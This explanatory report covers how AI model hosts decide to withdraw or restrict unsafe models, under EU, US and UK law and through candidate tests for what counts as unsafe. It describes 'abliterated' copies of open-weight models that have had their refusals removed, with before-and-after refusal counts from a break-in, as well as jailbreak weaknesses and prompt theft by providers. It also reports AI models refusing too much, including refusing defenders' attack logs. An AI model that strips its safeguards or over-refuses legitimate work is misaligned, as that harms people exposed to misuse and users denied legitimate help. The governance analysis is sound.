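# When AI model hosts should withdraw a model as unsafe, and how they define and test "unsafe"

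## What model hosts are and what withdrawing a model does

A model host is a company that gives people access to AI models, most of them built by others. Some hosts store model files for download. Others run the models on their own machines and sell the answers, or pass requests to a company that does. Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (news.baeke.info, 2026), a secondhand summary of the company's later figures, puts the number of models at 2.96 million. No staff could closely examine more than a small share of these, so a host will often learn that a model is unsafe from a user, a reporter or a government. It then has to respond about a model it did not build and may never have run.

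In an early case from the summer of 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, further trained an existing language model on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. He let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post over 30,000 messages on that board and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale (2024) recount in *Moderating model marketplaces* that the company had no content policy covering the situation. Three days after the upload, its chief executive offered to leave the model online if Kilcher added disclaimers and switched off the browser demo and one-click deployment. Hugging Face staff eventually blocked access completely, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

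The user was partly right. Gorwa and Veale attribute the difficulty to a model being both content and a tool. It holds content because a language model can reproduce passages from its training data (at least 1% of that data, in the case of the model Kilcher started from). It is a tool because its effects depend on who uses it and for what. GPT-4chan, for example, could be used in a harassment campaign or in research on detecting toxic speech. Because a model file is billions of numbers, a moderator can't judge it by looking at it, as they could a photograph, and its problems may appear only after people use it.

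### Four kinds of host

A model repository is a host from which users download files that other users uploaded. Hugging Face is the standard example. According to its *Hub documentation*, it keeps each model in a version-controlled folder, which preserves a record of its changes.

A managed catalogue is a set of models that a cloud company selects and runs for paying customers. Amazon Bedrock is the managed catalogue of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Customers send requests and get answers, but they usually don't receive the model's files. AWS decides which models to list, but developers keep some control over the terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, for example, lists AI21 Labs as the seller of its own models.

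An inference provider runs models on machines it controls and sells the answers ("inference" means running a trained model). Prime Intellect is one of many such providers, and much of what these companies serve is models that anyone may download and run.

A router passes a customer's request on to one of many inference providers. OpenRouter describes the work as choosing the model and the provider that serves it, spreading the load, and trying something else when a request fails. OpenRouter's *Providers* listed 67 companies reachable through its single address. Sacra's *Provider squeeze threatens OpenRouter* puts OpenRouter's markup at roughly 5% of what the customer spends.

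One company can hold several of these roles. Hugging Face also rents out machines that run models, and it hosts browser demos called Spaces. Amazon Bedrock is one of the 67 providers behind OpenRouter. A host's role for a particular model determines what the host can act on when somebody complains about that model.

| Kind of host | Model files | Machines | Requests and answers | Customer's identity | Bill |
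|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Stores them and can delete them | Only for demos and paid endpoints | Sees none after a download | Needs an account only for some models | Charges for machines, not for ordinary downloads |
| Managed catalogue | Holds them; customers do not get them | Its own | Pass through its systems | Account holder | Bills the customer |
| Inference provider | Holds a working copy | Its own or rented | Pass through its systems | Knows direct customers; may know only the router for the rest | Bills the customer or the router |
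| Router | None | None that run the model | Pass through on the way to a provider | Account holder | One bill for many providers |

Hosts may or may not inspect the requests that pass through them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated detection of forbidden uses, and for certain models AWS also stores what customers send and receive. Prime Intellect advertises endpoints (the network addresses where customers reach a named model) that log no requests. Keeping no logs protects customers' privacy, but it leaves the provider with little evidence if someone later asks how customers used a model.

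The router has the least control. In November 2026, OpenRouter removed three providers after the security firm Dragos planted fake credentials in about two million prompts and found that outsiders were reading and using them. According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, OpenRouter maintained that the breach did not involve its own systems. It could stop sending traffic to those companies but could not repair their machines.

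### Open weights, refusals and abliterated models

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users only the model's answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so people can download, run and modify the model. Many people call such models "open source", but that term strictly implies more about the licence and about what else the developer discloses. *Open-weight* is more exact, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) recommends it. People downloaded the roughly 1,500 prominent language models in that survey over 3 billion times between November 2023 and March 2026. One user can download a model many times, so this figure doesn't show how many copies survive, but it gives an idea of how much is now outside the hosts'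 control.

Most developers of well-known models train them to decline some requests, such as a request for help with a weapon. This is called a refusal, and a model's refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests it declines. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) counts refusal training as one of three layers at which a chatbot product can have safety built in. When the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, put political requests to several models, some declined in a few words without explanation and others cited law, policy or safety. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) mainly warns against models refusing too much, because a model that will not criticise a politician will also refuse to do so in every product that uses it. A model that refuses many requests therefore does not necessarily behave well.

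Because trained refusals sit in the weights, someone who holds the weights can remove them. An abliterated model is a copy of an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. The clearest illustration of what this changes comes from a break-in. In Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, the company disclosed that an intruder had replaced the model behind one of its endpoints with a publicly available abliterated copy. Prime Intellect then tested the altered weights on three standard sets of harmful requests:

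| Test set | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The company measured no drop in the copy's scores on GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) or τ-bench (tasks that require software tools). If its measurements are right, a customer with ordinary questions would have had little reason to notice a difference, and a host that tested only for ability would have approved the copy.

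Such models are common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, including both abliterated models and models retrained to comply. It also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that use or recommend them, and classed a quarter as malicious by design and the rest as ambiguous. A language model did the classifying in a single pass that no person checked, so the figures are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

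### What withdrawal achieves

A host withdraws a model when it stops offering it, by removing its files, closing its endpoint or dropping it from a catalogue. This can be very effective for a closed model. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which applies to models launched on Bedrock from 7 September 2026, a model normally moves from Active to Legacy and then to End-of-Life. Legacy is a notice period of six months or 45 days in which new customers cannot adopt the model. After the End-of-Life date, AWS removes the model from all its regions and requests fail, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer. AWS may drop the usual notice in an emergency or to comply with the law. Customers can still go to the developer or another cloud if either sells the same model, so they lose access completely only when the last endpoint closes.

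In June 2026, Anthropic abruptly announced that it would disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, for all users. The US government had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, but the order did not cover American users (Reuters report in West Coast Stat Views, *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for*, 2026). Tyler Cowen, an economist who sits on an Anthropic advisory board, thought a complete shutdown was the only practical way to comply (*A Dangerous Turn in AI Regulation*). Presumably the company had no quick way to sort its users by nationality. A supplier that does not know who its customers are may have to either keep a model available to everyone or withdraw it entirely.

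Anthropic was acting there as the developer, and a developer's decision to end its own model differs from a host's withdrawal. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 is the best-known example. OpenAI gave declining use as the reason, but The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain. Doctors had linked the model to psychotic delusions, and a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides and other harms. OpenAI had tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. OpenAI had trained the model and held its weights. A host usually has neither advantage, and its decision binds only its own customers.

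AWS's retirement dates for models on Bedrock can differ from the developer's, so one company may keep offering a model after the other has stopped. For GPT-6.1 Sol, however, AWS follows OpenAI's schedule, including OpenAI's exceptions for safety or compliance.

If one inference provider stops serving an open-weight model, others can go on serving the same weights, and a customer who uses a router may not notice. Under OpenRouter's *provider routing*, the router retries a failed request with the remaining providers and sends no traffic to a provider whose errors are far worse than the others'. This keeps services running when a machine breaks, and it works the same way when a provider has withdrawn a model on purpose. The router can also remove the model from its list, which stops requests through the router but leaves every provider free to sell access directly.

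Removing a model from a repository stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect copies people already have, some of which are later uploaded again. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found a large stock of models for generating images of real people on Hugging Face. Most were apparently uploaded as part of an effort to archive Civitai, an image-model site that had recently banned such material. After Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses, it removed some of the models but not all.

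10a Labs has the best numbers on how widely models are copied. It found 8,164 compressed versions of the uncensored models, which other users had repackaged to run on ordinary computers. That is an average of 2.4 for each original. 10a Labs concludes from this that removing originals does not meaningfully reduce availability. That seems right for the popular models, but the copies are unevenly spread. A single producer's 192 models account for roughly 1,800 of them, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals average fewer than two, and some may have none, so removing an obscure model early could well end public access to it. 10a Labs also writes that the copies from one large repackaging account persist elsewhere after that account's removal, but doesn't say how many.

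Two other findings from the study suggest that removing a model can matter even when copies survive. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged versions, so a repository that acted against those accounts would reach far more copies than one that pursued the originals one by one. Convenience also seems to matter more than availability, since 43% of the GitHub projects mention Ollama, which lets users install a model with a single command, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. A model removed from Ollama may therefore lose many of its users, though 10a Labs did not observe such a removal.

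### Measures short of withdrawal

A host can also restrict a model, which means keeping it available under conditions. The usual measures are these:

- A warning label tells visitors what they are about to download; in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), 1,916 of 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face carried its "Not-For-All-Audience" mark.
- An access form makes users log in and request the files; Hugging Face calls a model with such a form "gated".
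- Loss of the hosted demo leaves the files in place but takes away the easy way to try the model in a browser, as Hugging Face first proposed for GPT-4chan.
- A customer check asks who wants the model and for what; AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) requires a one-time usage form before a customer's first use of an Anthropic model.
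- Filters on requests and answers block harmful material on its way into or out of the model.

How much these measures restrict a model depends on how and where they are applied. On Hugging Face, the model's author decides whether to turn on the access form. With the similar form for datasets, Hugging Face accepts every request automatically unless the author chooses to review them by hand, so by default the form only records who requested access. Filters work only when a host handles the requests to the model, so a repository can filter a demo but not a model file that someone has downloaded. Filters are rare even on demos. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the non-profit AI Forensics found that only 3% of the Spaces it audited in 2026 moderated their output at all.

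## What the law requires a host to remove

A host seldom has a legal duty to search for unsafe models. In the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, the duty to remove something usually begins when the host learns about a particular file, page or image, most often through a complaint. As of December 2026, apart from copyright law, most of the law that could require a host to take down a model concerns sexual images of real people or of children. None of the statutes discussed here expressly requires a host to remove a language model because it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

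### Notices under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Its duties grow with the size, reach and risk of the service (White & Case, *Online Safety Regulation*, 2026), but three of its articles matter to hosts of every size.

Article 6 of the DSA exempts a company from liability for information it stores at a user's request, as long as the company does not know that the information is illegal. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the information or block access to it, or it loses the exemption. The DSA sets no deadline in hours. A host that loses the exemption is liable only if a claimant or prosecutor can show that it broke some other law. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users store.

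Under Article 16, a hosting service must let anyone report illegal content electronically. A complete notice explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact location, identifies the sender (except in reports of child sexual abuse) and states that the sender believes the complaint is accurate. Such a notice gives the host knowledge of the illegal content only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". The host must acknowledge the notice and send its decision, both without undue delay.

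Article 17 requires a host that removes, demotes or disables access to content to give the uploader a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts, the law or contract term the host relied on, any use of automation and the ways to contest the decision. This also applies when the host enforces its own rules, so a repository that blocks a model as "unsafe" must name the term the model violated. Platforms above the small-enterprise threshold must also accept complaints about such decisions for at least six months.

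A model file fits this scheme fairly well because it is information that a user has asked the repository to store. The DSA's definition of illegal content covers any information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. Gorwa and Veale add that hosting a model that readily reproduces illegal material from its training data is functionally the same as hosting the material. They compare such a model to a compressed file that everyone knows how to open.

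The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) used Article 16 against the apps of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, after finding that it was illegally transferring users' personal data to China. On 6 May 2025, the commissioner asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores or meet the legal conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did not comply, and on 27 June the commissioner sent Article 16 notices to Apple and Google, which run the stores. Article 16 required them to review the notices, but not to agree with them. According to the headline of Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*, Google refused, but a headline is weak evidence. No answer from Apple seems to be on record.

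A refusal would have been defensible, because deciding whether a transfer of data to China is lawful seems to require a detailed legal examination of contracts, safeguards and Chinese surveillance law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that such notices make app stores quasi-judicial arbiters of data protection disputes, and that an app could end up "illegal" in one country and acceptable in another because of a non-binding notice. The complaint also concerned DeepSeek's own service. A European inference provider that runs DeepSeek's open weights on its own machines does not send data to China by doing so, and the same notice would have had little force against that provider or a repository that stores the weights.

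When a court or authority with the necessary power orders a host to act against specific illegal content, Article 9 requires the host to report whether and when it complied. This duty does not apply to notices, so a host that receives a letter from a regulator should check whether it is an order or a notice.

### Which role a host has under the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. An *importer* is an EU company that first brings into the EU a system carrying a non-EU company's name. A *distributor* is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes a system available in the EU.

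The Act's definition of "distributor", the role that seems to fit a host best, covers AI systems and not models. According to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy. Under Recital 97, a model is a component that becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. On this reading, a browser demo is a system, but a file of weights alone probably isn't.

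| Host | Likely AI Act role | DSA liability exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Perhaps distributor of demos; probably no role for bare weights | Good claim for users' uploads |
| Managed catalogue | Provider of its own models; perhaps distributor or importer of others' systems | Doubtful for models it selected; better for customers' uploads |
| Inference provider | Perhaps distributor; provider if it sells a system under its own name | As for a managed catalogue |
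| Router | Distributor at most, unless it sells a system under its own name | Unsettled |

A managed catalogue's claim to the hosting exemption is doubtful because its operator chooses and runs the models. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, sellers' offers.

The router's position is the least clear. Article 4 of the DSA exempts a "mere conduit" that passes information along, but only if it does not initiate the transmission, select the receiver or alter the information. A router's main business is choosing which provider receives a request, so it may not qualify. It could argue instead that it hosts listings on behalf of providers, but that argument would not cover a list it compiles itself. No statute discussed here mentions routers, so a careful operator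 would act on a clear notice as if it had no exemption.

Under Article 24 of the AI Act, a distributor with reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the rules must make sure that someone corrects, withdraws or recalls it. This duty does not apply yet, so it matters little for now who counts as a distributor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for systems with the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are regulated products or safety components of them.

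### The EU bans of 2 December 2026

The same regulation adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which apply from 2 December 2026. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns systems that generate child sexual abuse material. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

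A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make the forbidden material, as with an app sold for undressing people in photos. It also breaks the ban if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification. A general image editor that undresses people on a simple request could therefore fall under the ban even if its maker never advertised the function. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material. Personal use does not make someone a deployer, so national criminal law governs a person who uses such a system at home to undress a classmate in a photo.

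The bans do not directly cover a host that only distributes someone else's tool. They prohibit placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The AI Act defines placing on the market as *first* making a system available in the EU, and the amendment does not list later distribution as a prohibited act. The amendment's recitals discuss the obligations of providers and deployers but do not mention distributors in that context. A host is covered when it is the provider, for example when it sells an image editor under its own name.

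The ban also affects other hosts through the DSA. Once EU law prohibits supplying a tool, a page offering that tool is very likely illegal content, and a clear notice about it would put the host's exemption at risk. This is an inference from the two laws together, but it follows closely from the DSA's broad definition of illegal content. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, had supported the ban, arguing that the DSA mainly addresses how such images spread on platforms. The ban gives people a reason to complain about the tool as well as the images.

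It is harder to tell who counts as the provider of a browser demo. Engadget reported that AI Forensics found popular demos on Hugging Face that digitally undressed a woman on request. The user who built such a demo is more likely to be the provider than Hugging Face, but the demo runs on machines that Hugging Face controls. Recital 12 of the European Union regulation mentions providers "retaining effective control" through a platform or web interface and suggests that they could follow up and report misuse. It does not explain who has that control when one party writes the demo and another runs it.

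The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover Article 5, so the article still applies to them. Under the recital, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the developer released the system. For an open-weight model, it could mean publishing a corrected version and asking hosts to remove the old one.

Under Recital 13, the ban on child abuse material should not prevent testing of a system's compliance where national law provides a "without right" defence. This protection depends on the country, so a host should get legal advice before it tries to produce such images, even as a test.

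### United States

Section 230 of the Communications Act, added in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Whether it covers AI models is disputed, and the answer may be different for a model's files and its outputs.

A repository has a strong argument about files, since the uploader provided them. A claimant could reply that the lawsuit concerns a defective product, not a publication. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed such a claim over Snapchat's speed filter. But Snap designed that filter, while a repository does not design the models its users upload.

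The argument that Section 230 protects hosts is weaker for a model's outputs. The law does not protect a company that is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information, and a model's answer does not exist until the host's machine produces it. During argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside the protection for this reason, though his remark is not binding. Hosts can respond that the developer's training and the user's request determined the text, while they supplied only computing power. A router has a better case than an inference provider because it receives the answer from another company.

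Even where Section 230 applies, it gives a host a defence but does not specify what the host must remove. It does not block federal criminal prosecutions, and it separately protects good-faith decisions to restrict objectionable material. A US host is therefore usually free to keep or withdraw a lawful model, subject to its contracts and any direct government order, such as the one against Fable 5.

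Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms that mainly offer a forum for user-generated content to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or their representative. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The duty covers AI-made images, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. It applies only to depictions, so if a repository's model page displays sample nudes of a real woman, a valid request would require the repository to remove the samples but not the model file that made them.

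California has gone further and written a rule for sites that host models, although the rule is about labelling. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), defines a "GenAI hosting platform" as a website or app that makes a generative system's source code or weights available for download by Californians. From 1 January 2027, such a platform may not "knowingly make available" a system that does not place the disclosures required elsewhere in the Act. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), these disclosures are a hidden mark in AI-generated images, video and audio and the option of a visible one, and the requirement has applied to large developers since 2 August 2026.

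As of December 2026, the hosting duty is weeks from taking effect. It will apply to repositories, but catalogues, inference providers and routers that offer no downloads fall outside the definition. The Act leaves some doubt about which models the duty covers, because the disclosure duty binds only developers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, while the hosting clause has no such threshold. A repository could reasonably read the clause as covering only systems whose developers owe the disclosures, but the wording permits a broader reading that would include many hobbyists' image models.

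The penalty is $5,000 per violation. For developers, large platforms and device makers, the Act counts each day as a separate violation, but that clause does not list hosting platforms. Only public authorities can sue, so a private complaint matters mainly because it makes it hard for the host to claim later that it didn't know.

### United Kingdom

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, which is wide enough to cover model weights, a demo or an endpoint. The maximum sentence is five years, and company officers who consent to the offence or connive in it are also liable.

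The section *Child sexual abuse image-generators* was not yet in force when the Act received Royal Assent, and its official text was still labelled "prospective" in August 2026. Ministers can bring it into force without a further Act, so a host should check for a commencement order.

Unlike the EU bans, the UK offence has explicit terms for hosts. An internet service that stores a user's file does not commit the offence if it did not know what the file was when it received it, and promptly removes it or disables access on finding out. A repository could rely on this exemption, but a router probably could not, because it stores no model. The separate exemption for conduits probably would not cover a router either, because it excludes a service that selects the recipient of a transmission. The router would have to rely on the general defence that it neither knew nor had cause to suspect what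 it was supplying, which would be very hard to prove after a detailed notice.

Hosts may be liable even before the new offence starts. Gorwa and Veale point out that existing law on indecent images of children covers data "capable of conversion" into a computer-made image, and they think a generative model could meet that description in some conditions.

For adults, the UK government's summary of the Act, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), lists a ban on making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply "nudification tools". Hanson and Levitt (2026) explain in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the government added the clause after an amendment from Baroness Bertin. The summary also lists a 48-hour takedown duty for platforms, which, like the US duty, concerns intimate images. These provisions may start on different dates, so each start date needs checking.

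A repository where users share material with each other may also be a "user-to-user service" under the Online Safety Act 2023. It would then have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content before anyone complains, which is more than the DSA requires of a host of ordinary size.

### How much of the regulatory gap has closed

Gorwa and Veale argued in 2024 that model repositories and similar sites fall between platform law and AI law. The heaviest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub, a much older software site, claimed 11 to 12 million in 2023, and Hugging Face probably had fewer. The threshold counts only visitors, but a repository may affect far more people, because one developer can download a model and build a product for millions. The AI Act focuses on those who build and use AI systems. Gorwa and Veale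 warned that classifying a repository as a distributor would put product-safety law on "a head-on collision" with the liability exemption for user uploads.

In 2026 the European Union connected the two laws by giving the European Commission power to supervise AI systems that are, or are part of, the very largest platforms and search engines. The platform's risk assessment under the DSA is the starting point. The change doesn't apply to repositories below the size threshold, so that gap remains.

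A conflict between the AI Act and the DSA is now less likely, though lawyers could still dispute borderline cases. Article 2(5) of the final AI Act preserves the DSA's liability exemptions, so a repository does not lose its protection merely by being a distributor. The DSA also leaves product-safety law intact. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* lists the market surveillance regulation among the laws the DSA does not displace. Gorwa and Veale noted that this regulation lets authorities order takedowns and obliges intermediaries to cooperate. A regulator therefore has a way to act against a host, even though the AI Act contains no rule written specifically for hosts.

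The largest change is that the EU bans and the UK offences target the tools that generate abusive images. In 2024, a host could fairly say that most law in this area addressed the images themselves, with a few exceptions such as UK law on child abuse material. The EU and UK rules also set different tests. Gorwa and Veale distinguished between judging a model by its intended use, by misuse that has come to light, and by what it could do, and compared these to legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. The UK offence on child abuse images depends first on what the tool was made or adapted for. The EU goes further towards capability, since a foreseeable result can be enough, but a provider can rely on adequate safeguards as a defence. Neither makes an unknowing host strictly liable for what a user uploads.

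The law still leaves about the same gap for abliterated language models. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it under Article 93 of the AI Act, but someone who strips out a model's refusals will seldom count as its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier generally becomes the provider only by using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and abliteration uses a tiny fraction of that. The original developer has no obvious responsibility for the altered copy, and the repository that stores it has no specific duty to act.

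### One notice sent to two hosts

Suppose a woman in Germany finds a small add-on for an image model that someone trained on her photographs to produce realistic nude pictures of her. The repository page has the file, four sample pictures and a working demo. An inference provider also serves the model, which customers can reach through a router. On Monday, 7 December 2026, she sends both the repository and the router a notice with the URLs, her name and a statement that she never consented.

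The illegality is clear without a detailed legal examination, so the repository now has knowledge under the DSA. The AI Act has prohibited the tool's evident purpose since the previous Wednesday. The router can delist the model and forward the notice to the inference provider.

| Step | Repository | Router | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the notice | Required | Required if it counts as a hosting service | Without undue delay |
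| Deal with the model | Remove the file and demo, or lose the EU exemption | Delist the model and stop routing to it; its exemption is uncertain | "Expeditiously"; no fixed number of hours |
| Deal with the sample pictures | Remove them and known identical copies, if the Take It Down Act covers the site | Nothing, unless its own pages show them | Within 48 hours of a valid request: Wednesday, 9 December |
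| Tell the woman the decision | Required, with her options for contesting it | Required if it counts as a hosting service | Without undue delay |
| Give reasons to the other side | Statement to the uploader | Statement to the inference provider, if the router hosts that provider's listing | At the latest when the restriction takes effect |

The only fixed deadline, 48 hours, applies to the four pictures, although the file can produce any number of new ones. A sensible repository would take everything down at once, well before the deadline. It should keep a private record of the page in case the uploader contests the decision or the police ask for it. If the material showed a child, however, keeping copies could be a crime, and the host would have to follow its country's reporting and preservation rules.

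The same notice from a regulator would have the same legal effect as the woman's. If the regulator issued a binding order instead, the host would have to comply with its terms or challenge it, and report what it had done.

The result would be different for a notice about an abliterated language model that explains how to make a weapon. The complainant might be right about the danger but unable to name a law that the model's presence on the site clearly breaks. Both hosts would then have to decide under their own terms of service, and the repository would have to tell the uploader which term it had applied.

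## Writing a rule for what counts as unsafe

When GPT-4chan appeared on Hugging Face in 2022, the company's 2021 terms of service already let it take down any upload "at our sole discretion, if we have a concern about your Content". But Hugging Face had no standard for using that power, so its staff worked one out in public on the model's discussion page. The chief executive first proposed keeping the files online without the demo, but staff later blocked the model completely. According to Gorwa and Veale, employees explained that they could find no licence or access form that would limit the model to research.

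These two responses roughly match the two ways of seeing a model, as content and as a tool. A host that sees a model as content judges it by its output. One graduate student prompted the GPT-4chan demo with four harmless tweets. The first try produced a racial slur, and the third turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. A site that deletes posts like these has a good reason to delete a model that writes them in reply to ordinary text, whatever the model's author intended.

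If a host treats a model as a tool, toxic output is weaker evidence that the model is unsafe, because research on detecting toxic speech needs examples of it. The host then has to ask who will use the model and for what, which leads to a rule about users and purposes. Treating the model as content leads instead to a rule about outputs.

Neither the content view nor the tool view works well alone. UK terrorism law, for example, covers information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone preparing an attack. Gorwa and Veale think that a language model able to rephrase the gist of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, an old manual on explosives, would probably meet that standard. Most capable language models could do this if their refusals were removed, so a host that applied the content view strictly would have to withdraw most of them. The tool view would let a host justify keeping almost any model,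 because almost all models have some legitimate use.

A rule about outputs must also specify how easily a model has to produce the bad output. A model might count as equivalent to an image it could produce if it comes with a prompt that produces the image, if someone has published such a prompt, or if it is merely capable of producing the image. Gorwa and Veale raise all three possibilities but don't choose among them. A host can easily check for a published prompt, but under that test a stranger could make a permitted model forbidden by posting a prompt on a forum.

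### Five possible tests

A host can ask whether a model contains or produces illegal material, what use its uploader offers it for, what it can do, whether it has safeguards, and how the people behind it behave. These questions require very different evidence.

To show illegality, a host needs a specific file, sample or output and a law that it breaks. A rule based on illegality catches illegal pictures on a model's page, tools that the law itself bans, and models that reproduce illegal passages from their training data. A tester can check for such a passage by giving the model the opening and seeing whether it continues in the original words, but must already know which passage to look for. A model that expresses the same information in a new form, such as a biography assembled from scattered facts about a living person, is harder to judge. Whether that is illegal depends on the country.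 Under current law, the rule also misses most abliterated language models.

Checking a claim about what a tool does can also take technical work. In October 2020, GitHub removed a program for downloading YouTube videos after the American record industry's trade body complained that it bypassed copyright protection. GitHub restored the program after a public outcry and, apparently, legal advice that YouTube's measures did not count as copyright protection.

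The uploader's stated purpose is much easier to check, because a reviewer can read the model's name, description and instructions in a few minutes without running it. But this only catches people who state a harmful purpose openly. In 2023, the image-model site Civitai promised that people would review new images from models marked as depicting a real person or a minor. It seems to have relied on uploaders to mark their own models, which someone who wants to make child abuse images is unlikely to do.

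A purpose test also gives developers an incentive to add disclaimers. The developers of a popular face-swapping program on GitHub said it was not for "unethical" purposes, yet some of them contributed from anonymous accounts. Gorwa and Veale take the anonymity as a sign that the developers knew how people would use the program.

A capability test flags a dangerous model whatever it is called, but somebody has to run the model and know enough about weapons or hacking to judge the answers. It also flags the strong general models that most customers want, since defenders and attackers both need to find software flaws. A host can save some work by using one model's test results to assess related models. Abliteration left Prime Intellect's ability scores unchanged, so a test of the original model is a fair first estimate for its abliterated copies. The estimate is less reliable for copies that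 someone has trained further on attack code.

A host can test for missing safeguards by measuring the refusal rate, preferably for both the original and the altered copy. This test catches abliterated models that are not labeled as such. It also flags many harmless models, including small ones that could not write a working exploit and raw ones that never had refusal training. And it can pass a model that refuses plain requests but complies when users try simple tricks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports this weakness in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

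Hugging Face has itself had trouble with models that refuse too much. After an intrusion into its systems in 2026, its security team gave the attack logs to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained attack code. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* recounts that the team turned to GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. The episode shows that a host should not treat a high refusal rate as good in itself, though not that defenders need abliterated models, since GLM-5.2 was an ordinary open-weight model.

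Finally, a host can judge conduct, meaning what uploaders, users and providers have done, from incident reports, logs and account histories. This test is most useful for a router, which controls its list of providers but not the weights. When OpenRouter removed three providers over stolen prompts, the fault lay in how those companies handled requests, and the models they served could have been safe elsewhere. A conduct test is less useful for a repository, which can't see what people do with a model after downloading it. The test also works only after somebody has done something wrong.

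### What hosts have written

Hugging Face's first policy after GPT-4chan, published in August 2022, set rules for comments and discussions but none for models and datasets, on which it only invited public feedback. In June 2023 the company brought all of these under one policy and listed what it would restrict. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presents consent as the policy's core value, both for what users see and for how models represent people. Consent is a good basis for judging a model that makes nude pictures of a real woman, because she either agreed or did not. It is less useful for judging a hacking model, because the relevant consent is that of the target system's owner, and whether the owner has given it depends on who is using the model and against which system.

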